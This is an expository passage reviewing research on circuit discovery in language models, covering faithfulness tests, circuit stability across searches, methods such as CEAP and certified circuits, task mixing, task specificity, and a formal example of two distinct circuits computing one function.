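On the InterpBench models, again with values from other prompts, the rates were lower for EAP (7.2%), EAP-IG (2.5%) and ACDC (8.4%) but higher for subnetwork probing (16.2%). To run these models' reference circuits faithfully, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of each chosen node, which enlarged one circuit from 30 edges to 587. This practice can inflate scores when researchers apply it to circuits found by a search method. The docstring circuit again did poorly, giving the full model's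 answer only 34% of the time. The circuits from ACDC and subnetwork probing did slightly better on average.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit still compute during the test, but they receive combinations of inputs that would never occur in the intact model. A circuit can score well because those inputs disrupt it less, even if it is worse at reproducing the model's answers.

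To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least half a point. For each pair, they restored the intact model's values on some of the ablated edges and checked whether ranking by KL divergence now put the better circuit first. They tried up to 50 random selections of edges on the validation prompts and confirmed any success on the new prompts. This corrected 96 of the 100 rankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of edges, typically the ablated inputs to a single node, was enough.

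This is good evidence that the ablated inputs can decide which circuit looks better. But with so many attempts per pair, how much the 96 means depends on how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking. The restored values may also give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnosis, not a better score. They add that even matching the model's answers does not prove a circuit has the right mechanism.

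### What follows from a high score

A high faithfulness score is evidence only that the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's performance on average, on these prompts and with this ablation and metric. The evidence is stronger if the errors on individual prompts are small, other reasonable ablations give similar results, and the circuit scores higher than random ones. This can justify studying the circuit on its own. But the score doesn't rule out other circuits that would do as well, and even circuits that mix parts from different tasks can be highly faithful.

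A faithfulness test doesn't support any particular explanation of a circuit, because it lets every node in the circuit compute as usual, whatever that node does. Testing an explanation requires a method like causal scrubbing. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a researcher who thinks that a node detects even numbers replaces the node's activation with its activation on another even number and checks whether the output stays the same.

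## Tests that repeat the search

Researchers can repeat an automated circuit search exactly, which is hardly possible with a manual analysis. Wang and colleagues chose what to patch next based on what they had just found, and picked the backup name movers with an arbitrary cut-off. Papers rarely record how researchers decided which experiments to try and when to stop, so another team can rerun the published experiments but not the search that led to them. In an automated search, the prompts, graph, metric, threshold and code determine which experiments are run and when the search stops. Anyone who has them can rerun the search, change one setting, or try a different method on the same data.

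Public code also makes faults easier to find. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested seven search objectives from the AutoCircuit library on IOI, and one crashed in all 220 runs because of a bug in the library. Analyses done by hand are harder to reconcile. Mahale cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior, and a third that judged both partly correct but not comparable.

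Researchers can repeat a search on the same inputs, on fresh prompts for the same task, or with one setting changed to a value that another competent researcher might have chosen. An exact rerun of ACDC should give the same circuit, apart from rounding differences between machines, because ACDC makes no random choices once the user has fixed the prompts and the testing order. Methods that train masks also need a recorded random seed. An exact rerun is a weak test, because a search that drops one of two redundant heads will drop the same one every time.

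### Fresh prompts from the same task

Méloux and colleagues first patched individual edges of GPT-2 Small exactly, one prompt at a time, on IOI and Greater-Than. For each edge, they calculated the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts divided by the size of its mean effect. This was often close to 0.5, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 might have an effect of 0.05 on one prompt and 0.15 on another. Exact patching involves no approximation, so this variation comes from the model and the prompts. With EAP's gradient estimates, the coefficient often exceeded 1.

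Averaging removes much of this noise. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, so even a coefficient of variation of 1 leaves the average uncertain by only about 10%. But the search then has to keep or reject each edge based on its average. If the 200th and 201st edges have average scores of 0.0101 and 0.0099, a 10% uncertainty can easily swap them. A graph with 32,000 edges can have many such near-ties.

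To see how much the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task. A bootstrap dataset is a random sample drawn with replacement from the original prompts, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They also ran it on newly generated datasets for the same tasks. In the table, overlap is the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, and mismatch is the share of prompts on which a circuit and the full model give different answers.

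| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Mismatch, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Mismatch, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
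| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |

The average bootstrap overlap is 0.56. For two circuits of equal size, this means about 72% of each circuit's edges also appear in the other.

Some of these circuits are too poor to show how stable a good circuit would be. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits from the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model about two thirds of the time. The new datasets produced IOI circuits in these models that were much better and much more stable. But poor circuits can't fully explain the instability, because on Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.74 while the mismatch hardly changed.

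Changing the settings can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts. On Greater-Than in the Instruct model, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 edges with a version of EAP-IG that sums the scores and replaces activations with averages. They found a circuit of 10 edges with a version that takes the median score and uses values from corrupted prompts. The two circuits shared 3 of their 35 distinct edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), and both had a mismatch of about 20%.

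That number is low partly because the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 can't have an index above 0.36. The change to the median seems to explain most of the rest. When Méloux and colleagues changed only the replacement values, they got a circuit of 16 edges, and the reported index of 0.571 implies that all 16 were in the larger circuit. A reader who saw only that index might think the two circuits were seriously different.

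Repeated searches in GPT-2 Small, with the data and several settings varied together, produced 330 Greater-Than circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the searches consistently excluded most edges. The choice among those 464 was much less consistent. About half appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and only 7 appeared in more than 80%.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, together with the variation in the circuit's mismatch. They tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which only one of the eight combinations in the table reaches under bootstrapping. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, try alternatives and vary the strength of the corruption.

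The instability may come partly from sampling noise, which more data would remove. Some may remain even with unlimited data because several circuits fit equally well, as researchers have shown in toy networks. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so it can hide a stable set of important edges among minor ones that change.

### A less noisy score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to reduce the noise by improving the edge scores. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one the same weight, but an activation may barely move in one step and jump in the next. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. For one activation $a$ and $K$ steps, the two scores are

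$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

where $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to it. An edge's score is the sum over all the activations it carries.

A rescaled version of their counterexample shows the difference. Two activations, A and B, contribute separately to the output.

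| | Movement in each step | Gradient in each step | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 9 × 1/3 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Most of A's change happens where the output doesn't respond to it. EAP-IG doesn't account for this and ranks A above B, while CEAP measures both effects correctly. Wu and colleagues proved that exact conductance always ranks such contributions correctly if the output is a plain sum of them. Later layers of a transformer usually combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee correct rankings in a real model.

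To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the circuits within each sentence template. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, and the largest of the four models was Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, whereas Hanna and colleagues had used five for EAP-IG, so the results don't show how much CEAP would help with the usual number of steps. CEAP can't remove the differences between templates, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model using different circuits.

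### Different edges, same behavior

Two searches can return circuits that have different edges but perform the task equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the correct next word is the target. The rule is the same in all five conditions, but the words come from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC 75 times, using three datasets per condition and five Pythia models.

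The edges varied considerably, especially in large models. Circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.385 in the largest (1.4 billion). In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than those from the same band, by 0.013 to 0.032. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

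Performance varied much less. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on another dataset from the same band, average accuracy was between 99% and 102% of the original. They also built a core from the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. A core limited to edges found in all five conditions recovered 67% in the 160-million-parameter model and 14% in the largest.

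Redundancy could explain why the two cores differ so much. Suppose the model needs either edge A or edge B, and each search keeps just one of them. If the search keeps A under some of the five conditions and B under the others, the strict core contains neither, so it lacks an edge the model needs. But one of the two must appear under at least three of the five conditions, so the looser core always contains A or B.

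The edges found in only one band were not specialized for it. In the largest model, adding them to the strict core raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. In a test that doesn't depend on ACDC, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with its value from another prompt. In the four larger models, at the layer where this worked best, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

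A test that finds no difference is informative only if it can detect one. The control experiment used ten small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The first token indicated whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers damaged the copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

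In those six models, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This is good evidence that the tests can detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but it doesn't show that they would detect a subtle difference in a pretrained model.

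The circuits from different bands were not fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92% on the two higher-frequency bands, but those from the higher bands scored only 72% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the high-frequency circuits. They repeated the core tests on subject–verb agreement and again found that edges specific to one band helped almost as much on the others. Both tasks are simple, and all the pretrained models belong to one family. ACDC also treated each edge as one unit across all token positions, so it could not detect bands that use the same edge at different positions.

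### Voting on the edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this kind of vote into a guarantee. Their program deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs the search on the remaining prompts, and does this 1,000 times. It keeps an edge only if the results give enough confidence that the search selects the edge in more than a share $q$ of such random subsets.

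The guarantee works as follows. If someone replaces $r$ prompts in the dataset, a random subset omits all $r$ of them with probability $p^r$. In those cases, the search receives the same prompts as it would have before the change. The share of subsets that yield the edge can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$, and the edge keeps its majority if

$$q - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.95$, the settings for their main tests on image models, the left side is 0.55 for one replaced prompt and 0.31 for two, so the guarantee covers only one change. Deleting more prompts extends the guarantee, to as many as 59 changes in their tests, but leaves the search with less data.

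Anani and colleagues applied the vote to EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small. The resulting IOI circuit answered every prompt correctly with 12.9% of the model's edges, while plain EAP-IG needed 30%. On Greater-Than, the shares were 1% and 4%. They stored and reused intermediate results, which kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. They checked stability across random seeds only on image models.

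A strict vote can also remove something essential. If the search selects A in half of the subsets and B in the other half, neither reaches 95%, and the program drops both. The perfect scores on GPT-2 Small suggest that this did no harm on those tasks, but the strict core recovered only 14% in the largest Pythia model, so a rule like this can lose a lot.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

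Source-level evaluation, a common way of evaluating circuits, can hide such losses. It keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. If the search selected three of a head's 200 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation sends the head's clean output along all 200.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the strict core's accuracy in the largest model was about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The strict core has large gaps for the extra edges to fill, but the full circuits in the largest model already averaged 88% at the edge level, so the extra edges could add at most 12 points to their accuracy.

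Source-level evaluation also gives the same score to any two circuits whose edges start at the same nodes, even if those edges end at different nodes. A high score is therefore evidence that the circuit includes the right nodes, but not that its edges are sufficient. Researchers need the edge-level score to explain how one head feeds another.

### Different analysts, different settings

Mahale's main experiment tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about IOI in GPT-2 Small. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale argues that circuit evidence is of little use for this if a second analyst would submit an incompatible explanation. The experiment combined published options for the search objective, ablation, corruption, metric, threshold, prompts and random seed. Of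 the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. Mahale's program also wrote a short statement of each circuit's size and whether its parts were mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement, produced for 41% of the circuits, placed the behavior in early layers, and the next most common, produced for 28%, placed it in late layers. Even with the metric, the most influential setting, held constant, the statements differed for 59% of pairs.

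Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and 27% had 10,000, so about 18% of all pairs combined one of each. Such a pair can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001, even if the large circuit contains the small one. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore do better than chance, but 27% is a lot of disagreement for such a coarse statement.

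Mahale also disputes that the circuits are interchangeable. Two circuits that each get 90% of prompts right would agree on 82% by chance if their mistakes were unrelated ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two circuits agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015. This is a fair challenge to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who reported that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the larger models but did not correct for chance.

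However, the low kappa doesn't refute their conclusion. Mahale's smallest circuits were right on about half of the prompts, roughly the same as guessing between two names, so comparing them reveals little about whether successful circuits share a mechanism. The highest accuracy was 95%, and two circuits that accurate could use the same mechanism but make their few mistakes on different prompts. A better test would compare only circuits that perform the task well and check whether each works on the others' data. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task.

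### When instability undermines an explanation

An explanation that depends on a particular edge or head is doubtful if that part often disappears when researchers repeat the search. They may have to say that the model can use either that part or another, and then show that both do the same job. If one researcher finds a behavior in early layers and another finds it in late layers, at least one account is incomplete, and researchers can't tell which from high faithfulness scores for both circuits.

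An explanation can hold up even if many edges change, as long as repeated searches keep finding the parts it names. In the standard account of copying, some heads pass on the previous token, and induction heads use this information to find what came next. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, every head that Bayat Makou and colleagues labeled an induction head was in the strict core, and in the 410-million-parameter model seven of eight were. The edges that changed from band to band came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. The account of copying is therefore more secure than any single list of edges.

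Some uses of a circuit hardly depend on the exact edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) averages directions from the features in a circuit to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. On Gemma-2-2B, two random draws of the example data gave circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The resulting vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and they reduced the unwanted behavior by similar amounts.

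Finding different edges is not enough to establish that a model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. Researchers also have to run each circuit on the other inputs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, and show that performance drops for a reason other than the circuit's size.

A stable circuit does not confirm an explanation either. Even if a search returned the edges from the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit on every run, only an explanation check could show whether those edges carry information about a name or a position.

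## Tests that change the inputs or the task

Every circuit search starts from prompts that someone has labeled as one task, and it treats them as if the model handled them all the same way. EAP and EAP-IG, for example, score each edge on every prompt, average the scores and return a single circuit. The result doesn't show whether the model handles some prompts differently from the rest. Repeating the search on fresh prompts from the same source doesn't help, because they contain the same mixture. To find out, researchers have to run the circuit on a different version of the task or on a different task.

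### One circuit from two tasks

Averaging edge scores across prompts can combine two mechanisms that the model never uses together. Suppose edge A scores 0.8 on arithmetic prompts and 0 on all others, edge B scores 0 on arithmetic prompts and 0.8 on all others, and edge C scores 0.3 on every prompt. If half the prompts are arithmetic, A and B both average 0.4 and outrank C, so a two-edge circuit would contain A and B even though no prompt depends on both. If only 5% of the prompts were arithmetic, A would average 0.04 and drop out of the circuit.

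Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) produced such mixtures on purpose in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. One experiment paired addition ("10 + 50 =") with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts. A negative score means the circuit did worse than the fully ablated model.

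| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's task, so the model probably handles the tasks differently. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

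The edges suggest that the mixed circuit combines the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. The mixture didn't have to be balanced. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit found on a mixture of 30% IOI prompts and 70% sequence-completion prompts reached 88% of the IOI-only circuit's faithfulness on IOI.

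With EAP-IG, all ten combinations of model and task pair showed this pattern. With plain EAP, seven of nine did. EAP's mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively covered only arithmetic. Rai and colleagues therefore say that mixing can happen without lowering the faithfulness score, but they don't expect it in every mixed dataset. Circuit size may also matter. The Llama circuits had about 50,000 of the model's roughly one million edges, which leaves plenty of room for two mechanisms. A search limited to a few hundred edges might have had to favor one task.

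### Variants of one task

Addition and identifying what is in a box are clearly different tasks, but ordinary datasets might also mix tasks in less obvious ways. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Each variant kept the rule that determines the answer but changed something else, such as the number of names in an IOI sentence, the wording of a sum or the position of the box in the question. They searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

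| Task | Pairs tested | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Three of them come from replacing the names in IOI sentences with labels such as "Person X", each in a different model. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the labels, where the labels' own circuit scored 0.83. On the names, the labels' circuit scored 0.60 and the names' own circuit scored 0.73. Some of the seven failures are less clear. In one entity-binding pair, the smaller of the two shortfalls was 5.9 percentage points, and random variation could explain just over 5.

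A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, that the two partly overlap, or that the search did badly on one variant. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on three-object prompts, while the circuit for four objects scored 0.90. On four-object prompts, the three-object circuit scored 0.47 and the four-object circuit scored 0.73, so the pair transfers one way. But the three-object circuit recovers less than half of the performance on its own task, so it is a poor guide to how the model does that task.

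Successful transfers also need careful interpretation, because the rule does not penalize circuits for overshooting the full model. The circuit for eight objects scored 1.98 on two-object prompts and passed, although it favored the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. The rule also does not account for variation from the choice of search prompts, which Méloux and colleagues found to be large. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

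Comparing edges would have been a poor substitute for these tests. The median Jaccard index for edges was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant had an index of 0.58. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with quite different edges could work on each other's data.

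### The same head with different inputs

Two variants can use the same attention head but send it different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studies this with ACC++, a program that traces a separate circuit for each prompt. When a head attends strongly to a word, ACC++ calculates how much each earlier part of the model contributed to that attention, and along which direction in the residual stream. It removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the head's incoming edges, and ACC++ repeats the process further back in the model. ACC++ needs one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

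Franco and colleagues then grouped the IOI circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split into two groups according to which name came first, the subject or the indirect object. In Pythia-160M, they split into smaller groups according to the wording of the sentence. One of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads appeared in both of its groups but received very different signals in each.

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the indirect object, "Kelly", is the second of the two names. Four heads add a signal to "Kelly" that causes the name mover head to attend to it. A language model labeled this signal as marking the second item in a pair. This mechanism can't work when the indirect object comes first. In those sentences, the name mover seems to rely on more general cues about sentence structure. A circuit averaged over both kinds of sentence would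 include the name mover and both sets of inputs, and a reader could easily mistake the two mechanisms for one.

The labels are weaker evidence than the grouping. A language model wrote each label after reading text on which the signal was strong, and a language model also judged how well the label fit. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the labels did better than chance in this test, but in Gemma-2-2B only 31% did. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce its signal.

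The transfer tests partly support the split by name order. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on sentences with the indirect object first scored 0.52 on sentences with the subject first, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those sentences. The subject-first circuit did transfer successfully to sentences with the indirect object first.

A model can use many of the same components even when its prompt changes a lot. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified attention heads tied to particular tasks, such as naming a country's capital. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave examples or instructions. Researchers therefore can't tell from the prompts alone which differences change the model's computation.

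### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Their program works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt, using EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress each set to 20 numbers and group prompts whose numbers are similar.
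4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The program's input does not include the task or variant each prompt came from. When the dataset contained several tasks, every group in all three models still had prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits from these groups worked on their own task and mostly failed on the other. Random groups of the same sizes gave circuits that worked about equally well on both.

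Variants of the same task were harder to separate. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the program sorted the prompts well, placing all of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts in groups dominated by one variant. The circuits from these groups divided clearly between the two variants for four of the seven pairs, compared with two of the seven for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

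Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups for the program, because its own rule typically made ten when there were only two or three variants. The results therefore show how well it can sort prompts when someone already knows the number of variants, which nobody does for a new dataset.

When a program groups prompts by their estimated edge scores, the resulting groups are hypotheses about mechanisms. The estimates may be inaccurate, and even accurate scores could differ between prompts that the model handles in essentially the same way. A researcher can test a proposed division by running each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts. If the circuits fail there, someone still has to study the prompts or the circuits to work out what distinguishes the groups.

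### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can work on every variant of its task and still reveal little about it, if the model needs the same parts for everything. Li and Subramani tested this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colors, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of nodes as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of nodes that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits.

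They then calculated three measures:

- **Reuse** is the average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.
- **Necessity** compares the damage from ablating the task's circuit with the damage from ablating an equal number of random nodes of the same types. It is the difference in accuracy as a fraction of the model's original accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** compares the damage from ablating the task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

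If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit of task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other circuits lowers it by 59 on average. The gap is 1 point, so the addition circuit is hardly more important to addition than the other circuits are on average.

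Li and Subramani did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons. The table gives the median reuse over models and tasks, and the other figures are averages.

| Nodes | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
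| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own, mainly because the circuits share so many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the start of the text.

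Some of this overlap is almost inevitable because the nodes are so large. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of its components has room for 24 nodes. EAP-IG selects MLP blocks for nearly all of them, whatever the task. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would ruin almost any task, and if removing either of two circuits ruins a task completely, the gap between them is zero. However, the EAP-IG circuits in the Llama and Qwen models consist mostly of attention heads, and their average gaps were also small, from −0.6 to 2.7 points. The result doesn't depend on zero ablation either, since the gap for EAP-IG was 1.6 points when averages were used as the replacement values.

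Some components seem to belong to one task. When Li and Subramani ablated only the parts of the addition circuit that another task's circuit lacked, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. The other five tasks had no comparable parts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a more successful search for task-specific heads. Restoring two heads helped the model compare numbers but had no notable effect on ten other tasks. Another seven heads helped only with IOI, and six of them belong to the circuit Wang and colleagues found. A search that ranks parts only by their importance to one task can't distinguish such heads from parts that every task needs.

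Ablating a task's neuron circuit harms performance on that task much more than ablating another task's circuit does, but the circuit includes only a small fraction of the neurons that matter on a typical prompt. Explaining only the neurons shared across prompts would therefore leave out most of what happens on a typical prompt.

On IOI, the shared neurons didn't affect accuracy. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features. These features are directions in the activations that a separate network learns to pick out. Ablating the 256 features in the IOI circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name more than 100,000 times less probable. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.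 The most consistent part of a circuit may therefore have little to do with the answer. On the other tasks, features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent overall.

### Changing the search method

When the nodes were components, pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. Switching the method therefore changed the circuit more than switching the task did. EAP-IG selected more MLP blocks and more components from early layers than RelP did.

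The low overlap may partly reflect unequal quality. RelP's component circuits had a necessity of just 0.11, so ablating them did little more damage than ablating random components. Li and Subramani also calculated RelP's scores at the corrupted prompt only, unlike EAP-IG's, which could account for some of the difference. But unequal quality can't be the whole explanation, because with neurons as nodes, the two methods' circuits were about equally necessary and overlapped even less, at 0.16.

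### Choices that come before the search

Researchers shape the explanation before the program runs, by choosing the prompts and the unit of analysis. In GPT-2 Small, a researcher who studies only IOI sentences with the subject first may conclude that the name mover attends to the second name in a pair. If the researcher combines both orders, the resulting circuit makes this mechanism hard to tell apart from another. In Gemma-2-2B, a researcher who analyzes whole components will find mostly MLP blocks that the model also uses for other tasks. Analyzing features instead may explain the sentence template.

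Programs can now make some of these choices. The grouping method can propose ways to divide a dataset, although the number of groups remains a problem. ACC++ doesn't need corrupted prompts and can find a separate circuit for each prompt, so the user doesn't have to assume that the model handles all prompts the same way. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) introduced a method that searches blocks, heads and neurons in a single optimization, so the user doesn't have to choose one level in advance, but its designers still chose which levels to include.

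People still decide which behavior to study, which prompts count as examples of it, and which changes to the prompts might expose a second mechanism. *CircuitKIT* can turn a structured dataset into a circuit-discovery task, but the user has to supply the dataset. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) also uses families of prompts that researchers wrote by hand, and doesn't assume that the model divides prompts the same way. A grouping program can't find differences in behavior on kinds of prompts that are missing from the dataset. If every IOI prompt contains ordinary names, for example, grouping them won't reveal that the circuit does worse on "Person X" and "Person Y".

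## What can be proved about circuits

Experiments test a circuit only on the prompts and settings tried, while a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Researchers have studied mathematically whether a behavior has only one circuit, how hard it is to find a circuit with a given property, and how much a particular circuit's output can differ from its model's.

### Two circuits for one function

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a network with six components, $v_1$ to $v_6$, and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network outputs the exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$) of all six components. The XOR of two values is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ each output $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ each output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$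 cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the network outputs $x_2$.

The circuit $\{v_1\}$ does this by passing $x_2$ on. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ does it too, without sharing a single component with the first.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_4$ | $v_2 \oplus v_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
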